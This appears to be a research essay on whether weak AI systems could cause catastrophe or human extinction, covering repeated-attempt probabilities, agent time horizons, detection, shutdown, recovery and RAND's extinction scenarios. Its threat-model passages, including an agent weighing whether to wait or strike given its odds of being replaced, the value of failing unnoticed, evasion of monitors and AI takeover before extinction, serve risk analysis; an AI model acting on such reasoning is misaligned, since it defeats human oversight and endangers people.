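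The formula is more convincing for accidents. Imagine 10,000 chemical plants with simple controllers, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a deadly leak. The chance of at least one leak in a year is again about 9.5 per cent. A leak doesn't require any controller to have a dangerous goal, and the failures are probably close to independent if the plants use different software. But each leak can only harm people near one plant, so having many systems lowers the capability needed for mass-casualty harm while hardly changing the capability needed for extinction.

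A large number of attempts also makes safety harder to demonstrate. If people will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per year and there are 100 million independent attempts per year, each attempt's chance of success must be below about 1 in a trillion, which is too small for any test to measure.

### When defences improve

Defenders can respond to a failed attack, so p need not stay constant as it does for a die. Suppose they cut p to a tenth after the first million attempts. The first million contribute 0.001 expected successes and the remaining 99 million contribute 0.0099, so the chance of at least one success falls from 9.5 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. If defenders made another tenfold cut after every further million, that chance would never exceed about 0.11 per cent, however many attempts followed.

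Defenders can only respond to failures they notice. *Minimum Viable Exterminator* distinguishes agents that people discover and stop from those that fail quietly, for example because the weapon doesn't work or the program runs out of memory. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed quietly, and the cult was still free to attack the Tokyo subway in 1995.

The chance of success could also rise if developers released better models in the meantime. If p increased tenfold after the first million attempts, the total chance of success would be about 63 per cent. But success would then be due mostly to the later systems' greater ability, so it would not show that many attempts can make up for low ability.

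### Attempts that fail together

If a plan includes a step that no copy of the AI can perform, such as resetting a mechanical interlock that has no data connection, the chance that any one attempt succeeds, p, is zero, and more attempts do not help.

For other tasks it can be hard to tell a zero chance of success from a small one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed a very small language model's answers to 500 competition mathematics problems. The model was right about 27 per cent of the time on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts at each problem it got at least one right answer on 88 per cent of them. A model about 70 times as large averaged 48 per cent per attempt on similar problems, so repetition made up for a large gap in ability.

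The small model failed all 256 attempts on 12 per cent of the problems. With a 27 per cent chance on every problem, it would have solved virtually all of them, so its chance must have been much higher on some problems than on others. It may have been unable to solve some of the problems it failed, although 256 failures in a row are also compatible with a success rate of about 1 per cent.

Repetition also helped only because a checker could pick out the right answers. Without a checker, the natural method is to choose the most common answer, which was right on just 45 per cent of the problems. An agent designing a weapon would often have no reliable way to check a design except to build and test it.

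Bay and Yearick found that repeated attempts at any one problem were almost independent. The attempts succeeded or failed together mainly because they shared the same problem. This distinction matters when nobody knows whether a model can carry out a particular plan. Compare two cases in which the average chance per attempt is 1 in 1,000:

- Every attempt really has a 1 in 1,000 chance. A thousand attempts then succeed at least once with a probability of 63 per cent.
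- There is a 1 in 100 chance that the plan is one the model can carry out a tenth of the time, and otherwise it can never do so. A thousand attempts then succeed at least once with a probability of only about 1 per cent.

METR's data on software tasks contain a similar pattern. Nguyen and Fithian report that when an agent tried the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases. If the attempts had been independent, with a chance of success that depended only on the task's length, the figure would have been about 60 per cent.

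Using different models adds some variety, but less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common. The researchers also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' choices had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent.

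A legal benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found even stronger agreement, with failing models choosing the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. But the models could still answer more questions between them than any one could alone. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, although a vote among 15 models scored only 84.3 per cent. These tests ask models to choose from a few fixed answers, so they are only a rough guide to how often different agents would make the same mistake during an attack.

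### Long tasks and Ord's model

A dangerous project would take much longer than a mathematics problem. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate how an agent's chances fall as a task gets longer. His model assumes that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, where a minute means the amount of work a person would do in that time. Its chance of completing the task is then

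P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h)

where t and h are again the human time and the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the same mathematics as radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time will complete two days' work a quarter of the time.

In May 2026, the best AI models had a time horizon of roughly 16 hours. On the half-life model, a task that would take a person 160 hours spans ten half-lives for an agent with that horizon, so the agent would succeed about once in 1,024 attempts. If a thousand copies each made an independent attempt, the probability of at least one success would be about 62 per cent.

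The rationale is that a long task consists of many steps, and failure at any one of them ruins the whole. The model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. It predicted that an agent's 80 per cent horizon would be about 0.32 times as long as its 50 per cent horizon, and the measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 0.25. The model fitted people less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies about 6 per cent at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20 per cent.

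In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had persuaded him that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. The revised formula is

P(success) = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

with k at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. A value of 1 would give the original model. At ten times its horizon, an agent with a k of 0.6 would succeed about 6 per cent of the time, so it would need only about 15 independent attempts to reach the same 62 per cent.

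But METR's success curves may not support that conclusion either. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the agent's failure rate within each task never falls, a possibility Ord had raised in a 2025 footnote. Zhao looked at how often repeated runs of the same task agreed, and found no clear evidence that failure rates fall within a task. For five of the best models in METR's older data, the results suggested that failure rates rise within a task, as they would if early mistakes caused later ones. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained its figures for how long the tasks take humans. Zhao warns that the analysis rests on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data.

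How much repeated attempts can achieve depends heavily on which account is right. The last row of this table is a deliberately extreme version of the mixture.

| Assumption about 160-hour tasks, for an agent with a 16-hour horizon | One attempt | At least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate, the same for every task | 0.1% | 62% |
| Falling failure rate (k = 0.6), the same for every task | 6% | Almost certain |
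| The agent always completes 6% of tasks and never completes the rest | 6% | 6% |

The high agreement between repeated runs suggests that the true figures are some way towards those in the last row. However, the tasks in these analyses took people at most about 30 hours, so the figures for 160 hours are extrapolations.

### Free retries and guarded targets

METR's tasks are also unusually forgiving. Ord notes that they involve no other agents and have lax resource limits. An agent that fails loses nothing, and the next attempt starts from a clean copy of the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, reported that agents struggled without clear feedback. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) does not treat time horizons as meaningful in some other fields, because the time a task takes a human is such a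 poor predictor of whether an agent will succeed at it.

A failed attack on a guarded target may be the last, because someone may notice it and shut the system down. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and a chance q of getting the whole effort stopped, then the chance of ever succeeding, even with unlimited attempts, is

P(success before being stopped) = p / (p + q)

If each attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding, and each failure has a 1 in 100 chance of leading defenders to stop the effort, the chance of eventual success is about 9 per cent. A thousand attempts with no risk of being stopped would have a 62 per cent chance. If defenders stop the effort after one failure in ten, the chance drops to about 1 per cent. A weak agent therefore needs to fail unnoticed far more than it needs additional copies.

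An agent that can save its progress also needs far fewer attempts. If the 160-hour task consists of ten steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, an agent that has to start again after every failure will need an average of 2,046 attempts at individual steps to finish. An agent that can tell which step failed and repeat only that one will need an average of 20. Programmers can often work this way because they can test each part and restore an earlier version, but an agent that has made a supplier suspicious can't undo the conversation.

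### Cooperation between agents

These calculations all assume that one copy does the whole task, but cooperating agents can divide it up, check one another's work and share what they learn. The forum post *on economics of a s i agents* argues that dividing a long plan is worse than letting one agent retry it, because each new agent is most likely to fail at the start of its work. With a k of 0.6, one agent would complete the 160-hour task 6 per cent of the time, whereas ten agents doing 16 hours each would all succeed only once in 1,024 tries. But that calculation assumes the group gets only one try at each part. If the agents can recognise a bad part and redo it, the group does much better than the lone agent. The argument also depends on a falling failure rate, which Zhao's results call into question.

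The most careful experiment on this question found that groups of AI agents did better than single agents on some tasks and worse on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 set-ups, using the same tools and total amount of computation. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a group with a coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every kind of group did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. Agents that worked separately multiplied errors by 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a coordinator checked their work.

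Groups of agents tended to lose their advantage over a single agent once that agent could complete more than about 45 per cent of the tasks alone. This gives some support to the idea that cooperation can make up for low ability. However, a secret weapons project would require a lot of step-by-step planning, which the groups did badly.

Each group had to share one agent's computing budget, so the experiment did not test what a much larger group with far more computing power could do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked as a much larger group, but they were far from weak, and nobody gave a single agent the same time and computing power for comparison.

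## Whether damage by weak systems can be stopped and repaired

Even if one of many attempts by weak AI systems succeeds, people may be able to stop the system and repair the damage. Weak systems might then cause terrible accidents but nothing permanent. The argument for this has four premises:

1. People notice when a system is doing harm.
2. Once they notice, they can stop it.
3. They can rebuild what it damaged.
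4. Small failures come before large ones and lead people to improve their defences.

For the argument to hold, people must be able to prevent, stop in time or recover from each kind of permanent harm that a weak system could plausibly do. Not every premise has to hold in every case. For example, good defences might prevent a disaster that nobody could repair.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic measures.

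Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. On their account, greater capability leads to a loss of control only if the system also gains power. Researchers who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power. They suggest giving each system only the permissions its task requires, monitoring it, making its actions reversible, and adding fail-safes that put equipment into a safe state after a malfunction. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because they think people would end up approving decisions without checking them, or careful companies would lose out to less careful ones.

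In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace also doubts that intelligence alone brings power. She compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an ordinary modern American, who can buy drinks from across the oceans. The American has more power because of society, not greater intelligence. Similarly, an AI system's power would depend on whether people employed it, paid it and listened to it. Grace was writing about systems somewhat more capable than the best humans, so her doubts apply even more strongly to weaker ones.

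But if a system's power comes mostly from what people grant it, they can also grant power to a system with almost no skill, such as the valve controller at a chemical plant. The safety of weak systems then depends on how careful organisations are about giving them access. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations are very careful when the stakes are high, and point out that most tools for predicting crime or child abuse still use simple statistical methods that are decades old.

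*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, replies that the least cautious users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals were slow to adopt specialised prediction tools, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and the group says this mostly bypassed their institutions. This is good evidence that AI can gain influence without formal approval, but weaker evidence about direct control, since a doctor who asks a chatbot about a treatment plan has not given it control of equipment such as a ventilator.

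### How soon people notice

A system that gives poor advice may do harm for a long time before anyone sees a pattern, whereas people notice an explosion immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody would know when a prediction was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals adopt AI slowly, but it also shows that a fairly simple program can pass its tests and then fail where lives are at stake.

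Even after people notice harm, they may not agree on its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such disagreement has slowed the regulation of social media. Investigators can usually tell whether a vehicle failed in a crash, but researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do.

The incidents of 2026 give mixed evidence. Hugging Face detected its intruders within days, but the Indian organisations affected did not know that AI agents had read their records until the AI company told them. A weaker agent would probably be clumsier and easier to catch, but that may not help if it breaks into an organisation that doesn't monitor its systems.

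How much a delay matters depends on how the harm grows. If a system does damage at a steady rate, then

damage = rate × (time to notice + time to stop)

Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes, so stopping its order router in half the time would have saved roughly half the money. Harm that spreads by itself can grow faster the longer it continues. If the number of infected people or computers doubles every three days, an outbreak noticed after 30 days will be 512 times as large as one noticed after three.

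### Switching a system off

A weak system is unlikely to resist being switched off. Grace describes programs that push towards a goal through fixed responses to familiar situations, without looking for new ways to achieve it. The program that sold futures in the Flash Crash worked this way, and its owner could have stopped it at any time. A language-model agent is less predictable. Anthropic found it hard to turn Claude Mythos 5 away from an attack, though even that model was running on computers that people controlled.

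Grace also compares AI systems to corporations, which pursue goals that don't fully match human goals, seek power and can do far more than any individual. People have kept the problems corporations cause within bounds. She considers several possible reasons, including that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, and that they may not be smart or coherent enough to destroy the world. The limits on intelligence and coherence would also apply to weak AI systems, but these systems don't consist of people who can restrain them. A program with the wrong target will turn off a tank's cooling if its permissions allow, even where an employee might refuse.

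Switching off a system helps only if the harm depends on the system still running. Withdrawing the faulty CrowdStrike update did not fix the computers it had already crashed, and a cloud of toxic gas would keep spreading after engineers disconnected the program that released it.

People must also be willing to switch the system off. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, they write, the result would be "immediate shutdown and redesign". They conclude that a system this literal-minded would never reach a job in which it could do serious harm. AI Futures Project answers with the case of Grok, the chatbot on the social media site X. After an untested update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abusive posts for hours. The company successfully shut it down but soon brought it back,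 and Grok lost very little influence, with millions of people still trusting its answers.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. A company might be so large that its failure would cause civilisation to collapse. For example, if one AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehaviour could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. They also exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and different pressures. This is a reasonable limit for one essay, but it means their optimism doesn't extend to nuclear warning systems or autonomous cyber weapons, which are among the most dangerous uses of a weak system.

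### What people can rebuild

Most of the damage in incidents so far could be repaired, because it affected data, money or services. Other kinds of damage are permanent or nearly so.

| Damage | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|
| Deleted data | Usually, if there is a backup |
| Lost money | Partly, through cancelled trades or compensation |
| Power cuts and crashed computers | Usually, but not the deaths they cause in the meantime |
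| Exposed private information | No, though people can replace stolen passwords |
| Deaths | No, though a population can grow again |
| A pathogen spreading among people | Very rarely; smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated |
| Copied model weights | No, because nobody can confirm that every copy is gone |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, so a copy could keep acting after the developer had shut down the original. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that models anyone can download were only months behind the most capable closed ones. They concluded that restricting models could gain a little time at most, and that governments should concentrate on resilience, the capacity to withstand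 harm and adapt to it.

The third premise is false for mass-casualty harm, because nobody can bring back the dead. But thousands of deaths, however terrible, are not a permanent loss for humanity as a whole. Q is the chance that humanity's future survives a civilisation-scale catastrophe. If Q is close to 1, then even if weak systems caused such a catastrophe, it would be very unlikely to end that future.

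### Recovery from a collapse

Very few people have studied this question. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, an interview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that Rodriguez may have spent more time on it than anyone else. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, she considered how likely humanity would be to die out within about a generation if a catastrophe destroyed the world's systems of government, food, water and power.

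| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure and a severe change in climate | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure and a temporary change in climate | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. For comparison, the highest estimate of the Bhopal death toll is 30,000, or about one in 270,000 of the people alive today. Among the dangers discussed so far, a nuclear war started by a false alarm is the most plausible way for a weak system to cause destruction on the scale in her table.

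Her optimism rests partly on supplies. In the mildest case, she expects leftover food and goods to last some of the survivors between one and ten years, which would give them time to learn to farm. The other main reason is that survivors would live in many separate groups. If each of n groups has a chance q of dying out, and their fates are independent, then

P(extinction) = q^n

Suppose eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is about 1 in 3,000. If the same people live in 80 groups of 100,000, the chance is 45 per cent, though Rodriguez finds it implausible that groups that large would be so likely to die out.

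The independence assumption is crucial, as she acknowledges. If a single cause decided every group's fate, the chance of extinction would be 99 per cent, however many groups there were. A drought or failed harvest would affect only some groups, but a pathogen that was still spreading might reach them all. An AI system still working against the survivors might too, though it would need to be far more capable than one that had only caused the original disaster.

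Historical evidence also counts against Rodriguez's view. The men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit lived successfully, and most of Narváez's men died in Florida, where food was plentiful. Both groups lacked skills that local people had built up over generations. She answers that between one and two billion people today are probably subsistence farmers, who already know how to feed themselves without modern industry.

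She calls her work a first step. For the section on the first years after a collapse, she spent five to ten hours on research and relied on popular books, newspaper opinion pieces and interviews. She also set aside the chance that survivors would never regain modern technology or would end up in a permanent dystopia. Her work therefore supports the view that humanity would probably survive a collapse, but gives little evidence about whether it would recover its freedom or its prospects.

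### When moderate harms add up

Recovery is harder if the next disaster arrives before people have dealt with the last. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how several AI harms, none of them catastrophic alone, could interact to cause a catastrophe. Bales assumes that nobody builds an AI with unlimited ambitions, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that many governments and companies still share power. His model therefore challenges the idea that people can repair moderate harms before they lead to catastrophe.

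The harms he has in mind include cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and easier access to weapons. He describes four ways they could weaken society's ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality could lead to unrest and weaker governments. Dealing with one emergency uses up resources needed for others, as when Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich and powerful people might do little because they could protect themselves, for instance by paying for private hospitals. And disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what had gone wrong.

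Whether this leads to catastrophe depends on how strongly each harm feeds the next. Suppose an initial harm H causes further harm equal to a fraction g of itself, which causes more in the same proportion, and so on. If g is less than 1, the total is

total harm = H / (1 − g)

If g is 0.5, the total harm is twice the initial harm, and if g is 0.9, it is ten times the initial harm. If g is 1 or more, the harm keeps growing until something changes. Bales doesn't estimate anything like g, but he notes that feedback is most worrying when it weakens slowly or not at all from one round to the next.

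He also thinks such a crisis would make it easier for an AI to take over. Governments in disarray would be slower to recognise the danger and agree on a response, and AI systems might already hold much of the power. With defences weakened, an AI would need less capability to succeed, so the capability floor would fall even if no system had improved.

Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve more study. He deliberately focuses on how things could go badly, so he mostly leaves out the ways AI could help people respond, though he mentions that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation and so reduce other harms. Societies have often recovered from several misfortunes at once, so g is probably below 1 most of the time. But his model shows that being able to repair any one incident doesn't mean people could repair all of them together.

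### Whether weak systems would give a warning

The fourth premise depends on dangerous systems failing visibly before they cause a catastrophe. This is quite likely for simple programs. A controller with the wrong pressure setting isn't concealing a plan, so similar mistakes will probably cause small leaks at some plants before they cause a large one elsewhere.

An agent that is deliberately pursuing a harmful goal might wait. Suppose its chance of success is p now and would be P later, and the chance that it will still be running with the same goal at that later time is s. If success is all it cares about and it can try only once, waiting is better when

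s × P > p

Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent has a 1 per cent chance of success if it acts now and a 50 per cent chance if it acts in a year. If it has a 10 per cent chance of surviving the year, waiting gives it a 5 per cent chance of success, so it should wait. If its developer replaces models so often that it has only a 1 per cent chance of surviving, waiting gives it a 0.5 per cent chance of success. It should then act immediately, and it will almost certainly fail where people can see it.

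An agent needs some ability to make this calculation, and a weak one might get it wrong. The most useful warnings should therefore come from agents capable enough to attempt something dangerous but not capable enough to realise that they will fail. Developers might skip this range if each new model is much better than the last.

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings, and that better AI also makes deception easier to detect. The latest evidence is not very reassuring, since GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests.

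### Whether institutions learn

A warning helps only if people act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation, in which companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the costs. They see the same pattern in self-driving cars, where Cruise had a worse safety record than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. The circuit breakers introduced after the Flash Crash are another example of people acting on a warning.

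In a 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan add the example of internet worms, programs that spread from one computer to another. Early on, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Software companies responded with more secure browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. Governments did not have to restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, and they think AI-assisted attacks will put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk.

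These examples support the premise for harms that people can survive and learn from. But many passengers and miners died before their industries became safer, and learning this way doesn't help if the damage from the first large failure is permanent. The journalist Derek Thompson, who greatly admires the original essay, also doubts that AI's dangers are comparable to those of earlier technologies. By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, he thinks AI is unusual because even its developers don't know some of its risks. If he is right, people might fix every fault they have seen and still be unprepared for the next one.

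A failure may recur even after a clear warning. Test data caused a false missile alarm in the United States in November 1979, and four months later test data was again entering the warning system as if it were real.

The response to the incidents of 2026 is also mixed evidence. The Hugging Face break-in killed no one, yet it prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and OpenAI let in outside investigators and later delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. This fits the fourth premise, under which we would expect developers to learn from incidents that do little harm.

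But OpenAI had missed earlier warning signs, some intrusions took months to become public, and the WorkOS case came three months after the attack on Hugging Face. Companies seem to have improved faster at finding past incidents than at preventing new ones.

Governments had also made limited preparations. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan wrote of people's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." But two months before the attack on Hugging Face, the 2026 essay called the US government's record on resilience underwhelming and said there had been no concrete federal action even on measures with broad support, such as auditing and protection for safety researchers. New York had already passed its law on advanced models, which shows that legislators can act before a disaster, although enforcement had not yet begun.

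### Showing that a system is too weak

Developers can avoid relying on detection and repair if they can show that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe. They may do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

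An inability argument is attractive because it works whatever the system's goals are. To make one, a developer has to identify the plausible routes to catastrophe and show that the system lacks at least one skill essential to each. Testers need to try hard to bring out the system's abilities, for example by switching off its safeguards, giving it good tools and training it further, because a poor score might only mean that they used it badly. They also need evidence that the system isn't failing on purpose. The developer then needs a margin of safety to allow for repeated attempts and for better tools that may appear later.

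This evidence is increasingly hard to get. Cheating has already made some models' time horizons almost impossible to measure, and no test can rule out the tiny chances of success that matter when a model makes millions of attempts.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. An inability argument is meant to resolve similar uncertainty about a single AI system. But unlike an asteroid's path, the danger from a model depends on who uses it and where. A model that is harmless in one company's office may be dangerous in another company's control room.

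By late 2026, developers could no longer argue that their models were too weak to cause some kinds of harm. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so it had to rely on safeguards and restricted access in that area. Anthropic still relied partly on the model's inability when it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This argument remained most important for loss of control, where METR was relying on it in June.

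An inability argument can fail even for a very weak system, because the harm a system can do depends partly on what it is connected to. The valve controller would show no dangerous capability in any test a developer might give it, but it could still kill everyone at the plant. A developer that sells a model to thousands of customers cannot test it with every machine they will connect it to, so the customers have to supply at least part of the safety case.

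## What human extinction would take

Nearly every disaster described so far would leave most of humanity alive. To cause extinction, an AI system would have to kill people who live far apart, in very different conditions, and who would try to protect themselves once they saw others dying.

### Why the last survivors matter most

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Killing 99.99 per cent of 8 billion people would leave 800,000, and killing 99.9999 per cent would leave 8,000. To leave fewer than 3,000, a disaster would have to kill more than 99.99996 per cent.

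Vermeer claims only that a few thousand people could recover, not that they probably would. This is compatible with Rodriguez's view that extinction would be more likely than not with so few survivors.

For a disease, the share of people who die is the share it infects (r) multiplied by the share of infected people it kills (L):

survivors = N × (1 − r × L)

If a disease infected all 8 billion people and killed 99.99 per cent of them, 800,000 would survive. If it killed everyone it infected but never reached one person in a thousand, 8 million would survive. A deadlier disease would not reduce the second number, because those survivors were never infected.

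Those people would probably live in isolated places and know about the danger, so killing them would take many separate operations over months or years. If they lived in 800 independent groups and a system had one try at each, it would need a 99.91 per cent chance of success per group to have an even chance of killing them all. AI agents in 2026 are far less reliable than that on long tasks. A program that does all its damage in one burst, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did, could not begin this second stage.

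### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to refute it by working out how an AI might kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or changes to the climate. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse that left survivors as extinction.

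The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways, from the team's report, that AI might lead to their use: a government could build AI into its nuclear decisions, AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain unauthorised control of the weapons. But even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, Vermeer thinks the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

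A nuclear false alarm is probably the deadliest way for a weak AI system to cause a catastrophe. If RAND's finding is right, even a full nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction.

The team was less reassuring about pathogens. It thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and that AI could help spread it around the world. The main obstacle to extinction was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to kill them too. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but did not rule it out.

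According to Vermeer, ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Vermeer calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but says it is unclear how AI would help cause it. An AI would have to organise production on an enormous scale and hide it from international monitors. A simple program with the wrong target might release gas that a factory already holds, but it could hardly organise a whole industry to make more.

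According to the report, survivors might not be safe either. Methods that would each fail to cause extinction alone could do so together, and a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. This makes the point about nuclear war somewhat less reassuring, although a later disaster would still have to kill the people who survived the first.

One workable scenario would refute the study's hypothesis, but examining three kinds of threat cannot show that no other kind would work. There is also no record to check the conclusions against. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes in *Extinction of the Human Species* that extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have no precedent at all.

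### Four things an AI would need

The RAND team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all four of the following:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
4. the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

An organisation could supply the second simply by granting access. The third is a demanding skill, because the AI would have to keep up the deception for the whole project. The fourth requires machinery that can run without people, which nobody has built yet.

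The first requirement does the most to distinguish extinction from the accidents that weak systems might cause. The plant agent that turned down the cooling, for example, would have no reason to pursue the survivors. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes shutting down AI development and recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures could raise the level of capability an AI would need to cause extinction, by removing some of the means of destruction or helping people respond sooner.

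### From a hazard to extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki break the path to a permanent loss into stages. In simplified form, their chain is:

1. AI contributes to a hazardous process.
2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. Attempts to intervene fail.
5. A catastrophe strikes civilisation as a whole.
6. Efforts to preserve or restore what matters fail.
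7. Humanity reaches a permanent endpoint, such as extinction.

Some stages may happen together, and some disasters may skip one. The paper's main point is that each transition needs its own evidence. Proof that a fault can spread through a power grid, for example, is very weak evidence about whether anyone would survive the result.

The earlier cases stopped at different stages. The gas at Bhopal had terrible effects but did not spread beyond the area around the plant. NotPetya spread to many countries, but companies rebuilt their computers. A nuclear war that began with a false alarm could reach the fifth stage. None of these cases gives a reason to think that every survivor would die. To prevent extinction, people would have to succeed at the sixth stage before it was too late, since nobody would be left to rebuild afterward.

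The chain helps to assess the claim that only a superintelligent system could end humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki reject that claim, citing specialised skills, wide deployment and errors that affect many users of one model at once. These are good reasons to think a fairly weak system could get through the early stages. They are much less persuasive about the sixth stage, because the last survivors would probably be the people who depended least on shared technology. A software fault in the world's food distribution would not directly harm a remote community that grows its own food.

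The paper estimates no probabilities. It separates mechanisms that researchers have observed from plausible extrapolations, and both from existential outcomes, for which the evidence is weakest. It suggests measuring smaller things, such as how often people detect a dangerous behaviour in time and how often they then stop it. Such tests could show how far a weak system might get along the chain, but they could not directly measure its chance of completing it.

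### If the AI took control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to human survival, thinks the RAND team asked the wrong question. It objects that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. It also argues that people who seize power rarely do so by killing everyone they want to rule.

The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI might likewise gain control of humanity by killing relatively few people or none. It could then cause human extinction by any method and take as long as it liked.

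The example shows that a population may give up long before most of its people are dead, but not that a weak attacker could make this happen. The German army had already invaded the Netherlands and had enough soldiers to occupy it. The occupation also ended after five years, when other countries defeated Germany. An AI that controlled the entire world would face no outside power, but it would first have to defeat or win over every country that might resist.

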